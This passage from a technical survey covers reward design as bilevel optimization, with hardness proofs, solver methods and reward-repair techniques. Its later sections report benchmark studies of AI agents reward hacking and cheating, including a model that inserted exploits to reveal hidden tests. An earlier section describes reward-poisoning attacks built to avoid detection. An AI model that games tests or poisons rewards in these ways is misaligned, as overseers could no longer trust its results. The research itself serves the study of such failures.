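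Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use similar arguments, but they usually penalize unsafe states rather than actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) models an unsafe state as one that the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −C at every step. Suppose a bad action leads to such a state within H steps, while a safe action lets the agent stay safe forever. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe action is better whenever C exceeds 1/γ^H − 1. With γ = 0.9, this threshold rises from about 1.9 for H = 10 to about 193 for H = 50, because the agent discounts later penalties more.

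*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty always makes optimal behavior safe in deterministic systems. With any larger penalty, the optimal behavior is still the best of all safe behaviors. The paper adds that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

An unnecessarily large penalty can slow an agent that learns by trial and error. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) found in a small grid with a lava square that large penalties slowed learning, while small ones led to policies that entered the lava. In their simplest example, an agent is penalized 1 for every step and is two steps from its goal but only one step from an unsafe state that also ends the task. If entering the unsafe state carries only the usual penalty of 1, the optimal policy goes there to finish sooner. The penalty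 must be above 2 to make the goal the better choice. When moves can fail, the goal takes longer to reach on average, so this threshold rises. Calculating their general threshold requires information about every policy that eventually finishes the task, so their algorithm estimates it from the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far.

### Forcing one target policy

The problem is also easy if the designer wants one particular policy, even if she must keep the change to the rewards small. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a security threat, in which an attacker alters the rewards so that a target policy beats every other policy by at least ε, and keeps the changes small to avoid detection. Finding such a change is a form of inverse optimization.

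As in policy teaching, the attacker only needs to compare the target policy with its neighbors, the policies that differ from it in a single state. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that if the target beats each neighbor by at least ε, it also beats every other policy by at least ε. These conditions are linear in the rewards, so the attacker can find the smallest reward change that meets them by solving a convex program.

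This program always has a solution, because the attacker can penalize each action that the target policy does not take. Suppose a neighbor scores 0.2 more than the target, ε is 0.1, and the neighbor spends 5 percent of its time in the state where the two differ. A penalty of (0.2 + 0.1)/0.05 = 6 on the neighbor's action in that state is enough. An attacker who changes the transition probabilities instead has a harder problem. It is not convex in general, and it may have no solution, for example when every action earns the same reward.

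Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes its average reward per step and that every policy visits every state. Banihashem and colleagues drop the second assumption, so comparing a policy with its neighbors no longer works directly. They instead solve a convex program with slightly stricter conditions. The cost of its solution exceeds the minimum by at most (ε/μ_min)·√(|S||A|), where |A| is the number of actions.

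### The cheapest of many acceptable policies

A designer who accepts any admissible policy may have exponentially many to choose from. For each one, the reward functions under which it beats every inadmissible policy by at least ε form a convex polyhedron. The designer can use a reward function from any of these polyhedra, so she has to find the polyhedron closest to the original rewards. A similar union of polyhedra makes bilevel linear programs hard.

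Banihashem and colleagues proved that even a rough approximation is hard to find. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems with an optimal cost of at most ξ from problems with an optimal cost above

> ξ·√((|S||A|)^(1−p)).

This holds for any fixed ε above 0 and any fixed discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, even if the designer does not care about performance (λ = 0). With 10,000 state-action pairs, the factor is about 63 for p = 0.1 and about 95 for p = 0.01, and it approaches 100 as p approaches 0. Under this cost measure, changing all 10,000 rewards by 1 costs 100 times as much as changing one reward by 1.

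### The reduction from exact cover

The proof starts from the exact cover problem. Given 3k elements and a list of triples, the problem is to decide whether k of the triples together contain every element exactly once. For example, if the elements are 1 to 6, then k = 2, and among the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the first and third form an exact cover. If the third triple were {2, 5, 6}, no exact cover would exist, because 1 would appear only in the first triple, 4 only in the second and 6 only in the third, so covering them would take all three.

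Banihashem and colleagues turn such a puzzle into an MDP in which the agent first moves at random to one of many states. Most of these are element states, where the agent can either take a forbidden action that earns nothing or move to the state of any triple that contains the element. The permitted moves already earn more than the forbidden action, but by 1 less than the required margin, in units that account for discounting and visiting frequencies. The designer can close this gap for all three of a triple's elements by adding a bonus of 1 to the triple's state.

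One more state, the cap state, limits the total of these bonuses. Its forbidden action leads to the state of a randomly chosen triple, so it earns the average bonus. Before any bonuses, its permitted action is ahead by k/l more than the required margin, where l is the number of triples. The average bonus can therefore be at most k/l, so the bonuses can add up to at most k.

If an exact cover exists, the designer puts a bonus of 1 on each of its k triples. Every element state then has a permitted action with a large enough lead, the bonuses add up to k, and the cost is √k.

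Without an exact cover, k bonuses of 1 leave at least one element uncovered. Smaller bonuses do not help, because the agent passes through only one triple's state. In the example with {2, 5, 6}, a bonus of 2/3 on each triple would keep the total at 2 but leave every element state 1/3 short. The designer would have to change the rewards in the element states or the cap state. The construction includes N copies of each of these states but only one state for each triple. A bonus on a triple applies to all the copies, whereas a change inside an element state has to be repeated N times, so its cost grows with √N. A large enough N gives the factor in the theorem.

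The published proof does not account for negative bonuses. For example, adding the triple {1, 3, 5} to {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {2, 5, 6} still leaves no exact cover, but the designer can put a penalty of 1 on the new triple and a bonus of 1 on each of the other three. The total is then 2, as the cap state requires, every element is covered, and the cost is only 2 however many copies there are. The gap is easy to close by adding a state for each triple, also with N copies. The new state's permitted action leads to the triple's state and beats a forbidden action by exactly the required margin. Any noticeable penalty on a triple then forces the designer to change all N copies of the new state. The theorem still holds, with slightly different constants.

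The paper's formula for N gives very large numbers even for small puzzles. For a puzzle with six elements and four triples, with γ = 0.9, it gives more than 10⁵⁹ copies when p = 0.1 and about 14 billion when p = 0.5. N grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle, as the theorem requires, but the exponent becomes very large as p approaches 0. The proof therefore does not produce any problem with 10,000 state–action pairs in which the designer would have trouble getting within a factor of 95 of the optimum. Roughly 8,000 copies would be enough for this puzzle to show only that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard.

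### When actions do not affect what happens next

The hard instances depend on triple states that the agent can reach from many other states. If all actions have the same transition probabilities in every state, the agent's choice in one state does not affect the others. For example, a website may choose an advertisement for each visitor without influencing who visits next. In such cases, the designer can treat each state separately, and Banihashem and colleagues give an exact rule for making a single admissible policy the agent's only near-optimal choice.

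In each state, the designer selects the permitted action with the highest original reward. If any other action's reward exceeds a threshold x, she lowers it to x. She raises the selected action's reward to x + ε/μ, where μ is the state's visiting frequency. She chooses x so that the reductions add up to the increase. In the ticket example, x is 8.9, because the reductions of 1.1 and 0.1 add up to C's increase of 1.2.

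The required lead is larger in states the agent rarely visits, since mistakes there have little effect on its score. With ε = 0.3, a state visited with frequency 0.01 needs a lead of 30. In this case, the permitted action with the highest original reward is both the best for the original task and the one that can be forced at the lowest cost, so the designer does not have to trade cost against performance.

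### A surrogate problem

In general MDPs, Banihashem and colleagues also simplify the problem by requiring the designer to force a single admissible policy of her choice. This surrogate is stricter than the original problem. Suppose a one-state process has two permitted actions with a reward of 8 each and no forbidden actions. The original problem requires no change, but the surrogate with ε = 0.3 requires the designer to separate the two actions, for example by changing their rewards to 8.15 and 7.85, at a cost of about 0.21.

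Any solution to the surrogate also satisfies the original constraint, and the best one is worse than the original optimum by at most (ε/μ_min)·√(|S||A|). The designer can start with an optimal design for the original problem and a policy that is optimal under it, then lower the reward of every other action by ε/μ_min in each state the policy visits. Any policy that behaves differently in those states then earns at least ε less than the chosen one, so she has forced the chosen policy. She has changed at most |S||A| rewards by ε/μ_min each, which gives the bound.

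The bound is useful only if ε is small compared with μ_min. With 10,000 state–action pairs, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.01, it allows an error of 1,000. The surrogate is also NP-hard to approximate within the same factor as the original problem. But it lets the designer search over policies and estimate the cost of forcing each one with a convex program.

Banihashem and colleagues also bound the surrogate's optimal value, which is the cost of the change plus λ times the loss in score compared with the best policy overall. Let Δ be the loss in score from switching from the best policy to the best admissible one. With γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and μ_min = 0.01, the optimal value is between 1.05Δ and 101Δ plus the error term above. The designer can calculate these bounds quickly, but they are too far apart to be of much use in estimating the cost of a particular design.

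### Local search in three small environments

Constrain&Optimize, a practical algorithm, starts with the best admissible policy and estimates the cost of forcing it. It then goes through the states that policy visits, beginning where the policy's action sacrifices the most long-run reward. In each state, it tries forbidding the current action, finds the best remaining policy, and estimates the cost of forcing that policy. If the new policy gives a better combination of cost and performance, the algorithm adopts it, keeps the ban and starts again. It stops when no single ban helps. The result is never worse than forcing the best admissible policy by the same method, but it is not guaranteed to be close to the optimum.

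Banihashem and colleagues tested it in three small navigation environments with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1:

- In the cliff environment, reaching the goal earns 20 and every other move costs 1. The designer forbids moves onto the cliff's edge.
- In the action hacking environment, three goals earn 50, 10 and 5, and other moves cost 1. The designer forbids the action that leads to the most valuable goal, because someone might tamper with it after deployment.
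- In the grass and mud environment, two goals earn 50 each. Actions in the four grass squares earn 10, those in the one mud square cost 2, and those in the 16 ordinary squares cost 1. The designer wants to protect the grass, so she forbids stepping on it.

For comparison, they forced the best admissible policy and a policy from a fast algorithm called QGreedy. QGreedy computes how much long-run reward an admissible policy loses in each state it visits, and picks the policy whose largest loss is smallest. The table lists the cost of the change minus the score on the original task, so lower values are better. The last column is only for reference, because the best policy overall takes forbidden actions.

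| Environment | Best admissible policy | QGreedy | Local search | Best policy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 | −2.04 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 | −9.54 |

In the cliff environment, the local search did not improve on its initial policy, which takes a longer path to the goal that avoids the edge. QGreedy's policy moves back and forth between the starting square and the one below it, so it avoids the forbidden actions but never reaches the goal.

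The local search made the most difference in the action hacking environment, where it sent the agent to the goal worth 5 instead of the one worth 10. This lowered the cost because the designer mainly had to offset the difference between these two rewards. The agent could reach the goal worth 50 from the start only 20 percent of the time, so that goal gave it less incentive to leave this route. In the grass and mud environment, the search again chose a different goal from that of the best admissible policy. The resulting policy earned less on the original task but cost less to force.

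When the researchers varied ε and λ, the local search still did better overall than the other two admissible methods. They do not report the true optimum for any environment, so the tests do not show how much further the cost could fall. The algorithm also needs a table with an entry for every state and action, which limits it to small environments like these.

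## How designers search for good rewards in practice

Besides local search, designers can use exact solvers, which can prove that a design is optimal, but only for some problems. For large systems, designers more often adjust the rewards in small steps, or train an agent, see what it does and correct the reward.

### Replacing the follower with its optimality conditions

A leader who faces a bilevel linear program can rewrite it with a single level and give it to a commercial integer-programming solver. The follower's response is optimal exactly when suitable multipliers exist, so she adds the multipliers as variables and the conditions on them as constraints. Let λᵢ be the multiplier of the follower's i-th constraint and sᵢ its slack, which is the distance from being tight. All the conditions are linear except one: for every i, either λᵢ or sᵢ must be 0. To express it, she adds a yes-or-no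 variable uᵢ and a large constant M, known as the big-M:

> λᵢ ≤ M·uᵢ and sᵢ ≤ M·(1 − uᵢ).

If uᵢ = 1, the slack must be 0 and the multiplier can be anything up to M. If uᵢ = 0, the multiplier must be 0 and the slack can be anything up to M. The solver's choice of the uᵢ selects one of the polyhedra that make up the set of best responses.

If M is too small, the constraints also exclude true solutions. *On Big-M Reformulations of Bilevel Linear Programs* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2026) gives an example built from the follower that penalizes fractions. In its simplest form, the leader picks x between 0 and 1, and the follower maximizes 2y subject to 2y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. The leader requires y = 0, which leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. If she wants x to be as large as possible, x = 1 is optimal. The multipliers λ and ν of the follower's two constraints must satisfy 2λ + ν = 2. At x = 1 the first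 constraint has a slack of 1, so λ = 0 and ν = 2. With M = 1, ν cannot reach 2, so the solver returns x = 0 as the optimum without warning.

With many such variables and further linear constraints on them, M = 1 again leaves only the solution in which every variable is 0. To check that this solution is optimal, the leader would have to rule out a better solution to an arbitrary yes-or-no integer program. That problem is coNP-complete, so she has no fast general way to check the solver's answer. Ketkov and Prokopyev prove the same for min-max problems without coupling constraints, and also show that the answer may not be even approximately optimal.

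In this example the leader can set M = 2, because 2λ + ν = 2 keeps both multipliers at or below 2. Such a limit is rarely this easy to find. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019) report in *There's No Free Lunch* that the set of possible multipliers is unbounded in almost all of the test problems in the literature. They proved that checking whether a given M preserves every corner of this set is coNP-complete. Checking only the multipliers that are optimal for some choice by the leader is as hard as solving the bilevel problem.

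Kleinert and colleagues also concluded that no fast method can compute a correct M unless P = NP, but Buchheim pointed out that this does not follow. He showed how to compute a correct M with polynomially many digits, although it is far too large to be practical because solvers allow small rounding errors, which a huge M magnifies. If a solver accepts uᵢ = 0.000001 as 0 and M is a billion, a multiplier that should be 0 can be as large as 1,000.

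Practitioners therefore often guess a moderate M, but at least one common rule for guessing it can give wrong answers. A value that is correct for one formulation may also be too small after the leader rewrites the problem. Sugishita and Carvalho found that this mistake caused the flaw in the earlier theorem about replacing coupling constraints with penalties.

If nobody can justify a value of M, Kleinert and colleagues recommend methods that do not need one, such as branch and bound. The solver splits the problem into a case with λᵢ = 0 and a case with sᵢ = 0, then splits each case on another constraint. It discards any case that cannot improve on the best solution found so far. The method is exact, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

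### Solvers for followers with indivisible choices

A follower that chooses whole numbers has no such multipliers, so solvers begin by ignoring its preferences and letting the leader choose the follower's variable, y, as well as her own, x. *Network flow-based cuts for binary bilevel programs* (Vásquez, Lozano and van Hoeve, 2026) gives an example in which the leader minimizes −x − 4y and the follower picks the smallest y that its constraints permit. If the leader could choose both numbers, she would pick x = 2 and y = 3, for a value of −14. But the follower would respond to x = 2 with y = 0.

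The solver then adds a cut, a constraint that excludes this pair but no pair in which y is a best response. One such cut is 3y − 2x ≤ 3. The lowest value is now −10, at x = 2 and y = 2, but y = 2 is still not a best response. Further cuts lead to the true optimum of −5, at x = 1 and y = 1. The leader can't do better than the intermediate values, so if the solver runs out of time, she still knows how far her best design could be from the optimum.

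*BOBILib* (Thürauf, Kleinert and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,654 bilevel problems with whole-number variables and reports the results of running two solvers on them with a limit of one hour per problem. The table gives the better of the two results for each.

| Result within an hour | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal solution, with proof | 1,027 | 39% |
| Proof that no solution exists | 33 | 1% |
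| Solution without proof of optimality | 1,175 | 44% |
| Neither | 419 | 16% |

Half of the problems have at most 200 variables for the leader, and the largest has over 700,000. Of the 1,027 problems solved to optimality, 579 took less than 10 seconds and only 39 took more than 1,000 seconds, so a few more hours of computation would probably not solve many of the rest. Thürauf and colleagues conclude that proving optimality is the main difficulty.

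A problem's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. *Network Relaxations for Discrete Bilevel Optimization under Linear Interactions* (2024) reports proofs of optimality for 18 of 33 problems with up to 3,000 variables and 3,000 constraints. By contrast, in *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025), the solver MibS solved only six shortest-path problems with 20 nodes within two hours.

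Vásquez and colleagues selected 125 yes-or-no problems that the library listed as unsolved. An existing solver solved 4 of them in an hour, and 12 with new cuts. The cuts come from a network in which each path represents one of the leader's designs and ends with the follower's best value for it. The full networks were too large to build, so the researchers limited them to 50 nodes per layer, which weakens the cuts but keeps them valid. Even with the cuts, the solver failed on all 25 problems from one family of knapsack games with at most 50 items.

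Reward designers can draw only limited conclusions from these tests. In the library's problems, the leader changes what the follower may do but never the follower's reward for each activity. The two solvers also do not accept problems in which one of the leader's continuous variables appears in the follower's constraints, so all such problems in the library remain open.

### Following the slope

A designer who has to set thousands of numbers can try to improve them gradually. She estimates how a small change in each number would affect her result, changes them all slightly in the best direction, and repeats. To do this, she needs to know how the agent's best response changes with the design.

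Suppose an agent chooses an amount of work y to maximize (10 − p)y − y²/2, where p is a tax per unit. An extra unit of work earns the agent 10 − p − y, which is 0 at the best response, so y = 10 − p. The designer's revenue is therefore p(10 − p), which has slope 10 − 2p. She raises p when the slope is positive and lowers p when the slope is negative, approaching the optimum at p = 5.

If the agent's best response y has no simple formula, the designer can still find its slope with respect to p. The agent's marginal gain must stay at 0 as p changes, which determines how y changes. The calculation requires the best response to be unique and to vary smoothly with p, as it does when the agent's problem is strongly convex.

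An agent that chooses among separate options does not meet this requirement. In the ticket example, raising the penalty on A from 0 to 1 does not change the agent's choice, so the designer's slope is 0. In bilevel reinforcement learning, where the follower is an agent that learns in an MDP, a common remedy is to give the agent a bonus for randomness. In the ticket example, this bonus makes the probability of each option proportional to e^(net reward/τ), where τ sets the size of the bonus.

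With τ = 1 and no penalties, the agent chooses C with probability 0.09. A small penalty on A raises this probability at a rate of about 0.06 per unit, so the designer now has a slope to follow. But the penalties of 2.01 and 1.01 that make an exact optimizer choose C lead this agent to choose it only 34 percent of the time. A smaller τ brings the agent closer to an exact optimizer but flattens the slope. With τ = 0.1, the slope without penalties is only about 0.00000002.

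If the designer's result is bounded and its slope changes at a limited rate, standard theory guarantees that she can bring the slope below any ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The guarantee assumes that she computes the slope exactly, which requires the agent's best response at every step. Even then, she may reach a poor local optimum, such as the tolls of 2 and 2 in the road network. A general guarantee of a global optimum would be surprising, since finding the best design is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for some smooth bilevel programs.

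*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) uses gradients to change the payoffs of games between several agents. Such games often have many equilibria, and a small change in payoffs can make some of them vanish. The method therefore uses correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal can coordinate the players, and allows each player to fall slightly short of its best payoff. It then selects the most random of these near-equilibria, which is unique and has a gradient with respect to the payoffs at almost every design.

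This rule selects the most random equilibrium, whether that is good or bad for the designer. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. In the most random equilibrium, all four combinations are equally likely, so the players match half the time. An optimistic designer would assume that they always match, because that is also an equilibrium.

Thoma and colleagues use one neural network, trained in advance, to predict the equilibrium of any game up to a certain size. They then use that network's gradients to train a second network to propose changes to the payoffs. A single proposing network handles two-player games from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 actions. They note that gradient methods easily get stuck in bad local optima when they work on one game at a time, and that training on many games helps the proposing network escape some of them. They do not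 guarantee that the network's proposals are close to optimal.

### Training an agent on every candidate reward

A designer can also treat the agent as a black box. She proposes a reward, trains an agent on it, scores the behavior and revises the reward. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as follows:

> choose R to maximize S(L(E, R), I).

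L(E, R) is the policy that a learning algorithm L produces when trained on the reward R in the environment E. The score S measures how well this policy follows the instruction I. The trained policy takes the place of the best response in a bilevel program, though it may not be optimal for R. The designer learns how the policy behaves by observing it.

The Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5, a language model that can also interpret images. The model divides an instruction, such as pushing a package to a target, into subtasks and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a simulated robot on each one. GPT-5 then reviews images of the robot's behavior, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the descriptions to write improved versions.

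Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 tasks for a humanoid robot. Each run had five rounds, with four candidate reward functions per round for the tabletop tasks (20 in total) and eight for the humanoid tasks (40 in total). They compared the system with Eureka, an earlier system that revises its rewards using only numerical statistics.

On the tabletop tasks, both systems outperformed human-written rewards, and the Reward Design Agent achieved an average alignment score of 0.95 out of 1. On the humanoid tasks, the two systems completed the tasks about equally often, but Eureka's robot kicked or threw the package instead of pushing it. A measure that records only whether the package arrives cannot detect this. Another model, GPT-4.1, produced the alignment scores by rating five videos of each policy, so the scores can also miss behavior that it fails to detect.

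The search is not guaranteed to find the best reward. If the designer deploys the same policy she tested, she does not need to know how a better optimizer would respond to the reward, but she does if she continues training or gives the reward to a more capable learner. Suppose the support worker discovers options A and C in a short training run, but not B, the stock reply. A penalty of 3 on A then seems to work, because the worker switches to C. With more training, it would discover B and switch to that instead.

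### Patching and retesting

Many designers use the simpler loop that Arbital describes, adding a penalty for each exploit they observe and then retraining the agent. A systematic version is a form of constraint generation, a standard method for problems with too many constraints to list. The designer picks an acceptable behavior, starts with an empty list of exploits, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the cheapest penalties that make the acceptable behavior better for the agent than every listed exploit, by some small margin.
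2. Compute the agent's best response to these penalties.
3. Stop if the response is the acceptable behavior. Otherwise, add it to the list.

The ticket example needs two such patches. The final design has the lowest cost of any that secures the acceptable behavior by the chosen margin, because each round minimizes cost under only some of the necessary conditions, so its design never costs more than one that meets them all.

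The agent never returns to a listed exploit because the acceptable behavior is now better for the agent, so every round except the last adds a new exploit. The loop must therefore end if the agent has finitely many strategies and suitable penalties exist. This argument requires an exact best response in the second step. If the designer trains an agent instead, the loop may end while there is still an exploit that training failed to find.

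The number of rounds can be enormous. Suppose an agent controls n independent switches and earns 1 for each switch that is on, while the designer wants them all off. Each patch penalizes only the exact pattern of switches she has just observed. With three switches, the agent starts with all of them on, then goes through the three patterns with two on, and then the three with one on, so the designer needs seven patches. With n switches she needs 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than a billion for n = 30.

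If she can penalize each switch separately, she can stop after one observation. After seeing all the switches on, she puts a penalty of 1.01 on each, which makes every pattern except "all off" unattractive. The number of rounds therefore depends on how many untested strategies each patch covers. In an MDP, a penalty on a single action covers many policies, while a penalty on a complete sequence of actions affects only that sequence.

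The first step of the loop can be hard if the designer accepts any of several behaviors and wants to keep the change small. Forbidding actions in an MDP at minimum cost is NP-hard, even though the agent's best response is quick to compute. Unless P = NP, a patching loop that always finds the minimum-cost design must therefore sometimes take more than polynomially many rounds or more than polynomial time within a round. A designer with a budget can settle for a less-than-optimal design, for example by using the approximation algorithms for trees and for deterministic processes.

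### Learning the patches from comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method for automatically patching flawed rewards. In one example of such a flaw, a designer who wants traffic to flow well rewards vehicles for a high average speed, and the vehicles learn to block the highway's on-ramps. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's original reward and adds a learned correction g to it.

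In each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected reward. It then shows a person pairs of action sequences, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, such as an older policy or a simple set of rules. The person says which sequence is better, and the method adjusts g to fit all the answers so far. The researchers assume that people sometimes make mistakes, but less often when the difference in value is large. If one sequence is truly worth 2 more than the other, the person prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 percent.

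If the person prefers C to A in the ticket example, the method could correct the reward by raising it for C or lowering it for A. It favors lowering the reward for A, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for some bad behavior. It also favors leaving the reward unchanged where the original already ranks a pair correctly. These two preferences weaken over the rounds, so the method can still correct a reward that is too low.

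The correction is a neural network that evaluates individual steps, so it can apply to many strategies at once. If the network learns to lower the reward for replying without reading the customer's message, A and B both become less attractive, even though the person has compared only A with C.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a guarantee for a variant of the method. The guarantee covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the true value of a sequence is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. In the switch example, the features could be the 30 switches, so the variant would learn 30 weights instead of the values of a billion patterns. When comparisons with the reference policy would provide too little information, the variant instead compares the two policies whose features differ most among those that could still be optimal.

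The guarantee bounds regret, the total amount by which the policies tried so far fall short of the best one. Regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. The bound matches, up to a constant factor, that of an earlier method that learns the whole reward from comparisons, so the proof does not show that starting from the designer's reward saves any comparisons. In experiments on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, however, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

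Regret counts rounds of feedback rather than computing steps, and the method does not limit the size of the correction, so the guarantee does not contradict the hardness results on budgets and least-cost changes. It addresses a different problem, in which the designer can recognize good behavior but cannot write down a reward for it.

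## Can a designer anticipate a capable optimizer?

The hardness results suggest a pessimistic argument about AI systems that learn from rewards:

1. Choosing penalties for an AI system is a bilevel problem, because their effect depends on the system's best response.
2. Bilevel problems are NP-hard or worse.
3. No efficient procedure can therefore reliably find good penalties.
4. The designer falls further behind as the agent becomes more capable.

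A designer can fail to find good penalties because none exist, because she doesn't know enough about the agent's options or her own goal to state the problem, or because she can't compute the answer. NP-hardness is relevant only to the third reason.

### Do trained systems best respond?

In a bilevel problem, the agent always takes the highest-reward option, but a trained system does what training has made likely, so it may pass over a higher-reward option that it never discovered or has learned to avoid. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), language models used software tools on tasks that also offered shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took none of the shortcuts and still completed over 86 percent of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares this with 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, from which R1-Zero was trained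 by reinforcement learning, and treats the difference as suggestive evidence about the effect of that training.

Later tests found much higher rates. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

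Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 successful attempts at benchmark tasks. The table covers the software repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that the models passed, and gives the share on which the researchers confirmed deliberate exploitation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
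| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The test setups differed between models, so Luo and colleagues treat these comparisons as descriptive.

The low figures for the latest models do not carry over to other kinds of work. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave nine agents assignments that called for independent work but included clues to the answers. Average cheating rates across ten categories ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra did not cheat in software engineering but cheated in every run of a category that included factoring numbers and solving subset-sum problems without code. Explicit reminders to work honestly reduced cheating in many cases but did not end it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven agents exploited them in 57.1 percent of runs, and prompts that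 stressed validity lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

These benchmarks define cheating differently, so their cheating rates are not directly comparable. They also do not measure best responses, because a benchmark score is not the reward the model was trained on. An agent that declines to use an exploit that would raise its score isn't maximizing that score, and an agent that cheats may still be far from the maximum.

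*Better Call Reward* (2026) comes closer to testing the bilevel model. It describes a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features of good answers, with no penalty for abstaining. The paper proves that a noncommittal policy is optimal under such a reward. Training led the model to this policy, and its reward rose while its correctness did not. In this small case, the designers could have predicted the result by working out the best response to the reward.

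A designer can also patch and retest, whereas the leader in a bilevel problem moves only once. Luo and colleagues repaired three benchmark tasks this way and found that blocking the recorded exploit was not enough, because agents could still reach the same protected information by another route. After the final patches, none of the attempts they evaluated reached that information, and they judged every remaining pass legitimate. A more capable agent might still find a route that these attempts missed.

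### From hard classes to a designer's own problem

The hardness results concern the worst case, so a problem's complexity class alone justifies neither optimism nor pessimism. The pessimistic argument holds only if fast methods fail on the problems designers actually face and near-optimal answers are useless. Weninger's knapsack algorithm came very close to the optimum on standard benchmarks, but exact solvers left most of the BOBILib problems unsettled, and the optimal way to forbid actions in an MDP is hard even to approximate.

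A designer can often choose an environment that is easy to analyze. For example, a company that uses an AI system to handle refunds could let it write to the payment system freely, or give it a form with five fixed amounts. With the form, the designer can list the options and use the same method as in the ticket example. She can also avoid loops and shared states, or design the environment so that actions in one state don't affect the other states. The drawback of the form is that the system can't find a better amount outside the five it permits.

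Several of the proofs also depend on budgets or modification costs that need not arise in AI training. A developer can change a number in a training program with almost no effort, unlike a teacher with a limited supply of gold stars. If she can write her goal as a reward for states and actions, she can give the agent that reward. She and the agent then have the same objective, and the design problem becomes an ordinary single-level MDP. Budgets and modification costs matter more for employees, drivers and other agents who already have their own goals.

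The second level returns if the developer cannot measure everything she cares about. Suppose she wants a robot to clean a floor, but the reward can depend only on what a camera sees. The robot might then push the dirt out of view. She can't copy what she wants into the reward, so she has to compare the robot's best responses to the rewards she can implement, and this comparison may be hard.

Some assumptions about the measurement error make the problem more manageable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent to do well under every true reward that is sufficiently correlated with the proxy. The paper shows that this is equivalent to a regularized problem, which adds a term to the training objective. The designer can then use a more familiar kind of optimization instead of an adversarial search over rewards, but must be right about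 the correlation.

### When there are too many states to list

Polynomial-time algorithms for MDPs are usually polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) distinguishes flat descriptions, which list every state, from succinct ones, which treat a state as a list of values for yes-or-no variables. Thirty such variables give about a billion states. STAR, the algorithm for dividing a budget over a tree, would need roughly 5 × 10³⁹ steps for a tree of this size with two actions, two possible next states and 10 percent extra budget. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible 1,000-word texts from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so no algorithm that visits every state is of any use when the states are such texts.

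When the problem is described succinctly, even the linear program that predicts the agent's best response is exponentially larger than the description, so the design question may no longer be in NP. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can then take time exponential in the length of the description.

*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) notes that many problems become exponentially harder when their input is written succinctly. A related case is an agent's number of steps written in binary, where a million takes only 20 digits. Finding an optimal policy for a number of steps given this way is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXPTIME, so this difficulty doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, whereas the difficulty of NP-hard problems does.

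Scale limits the agent as well. According to *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011), an optimal policy may need exponential space even in a compact form, such as a circuit that computes the next action from the state. An agent of realistic size could not find or store such a policy, so a designer who plans for an exact best response in such cases is planning for an agent that nobody can build.

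A designer can also use the structure that makes a short description of the states possible. If one of 30 binary variables records whether a robot is on a ledge, one penalty on that variable covers half a billion states. *Computational Approaches for Stochastic Shortest Path on Succinct MDPs* (2018) works with the rules that update the variables instead of with individual states, and its method applies even to infinitely many states. A large number of states is therefore an obstacle mainly when the designer has no such rules, or when there are as many exceptions as states.

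### Does greater capability favor the agent?

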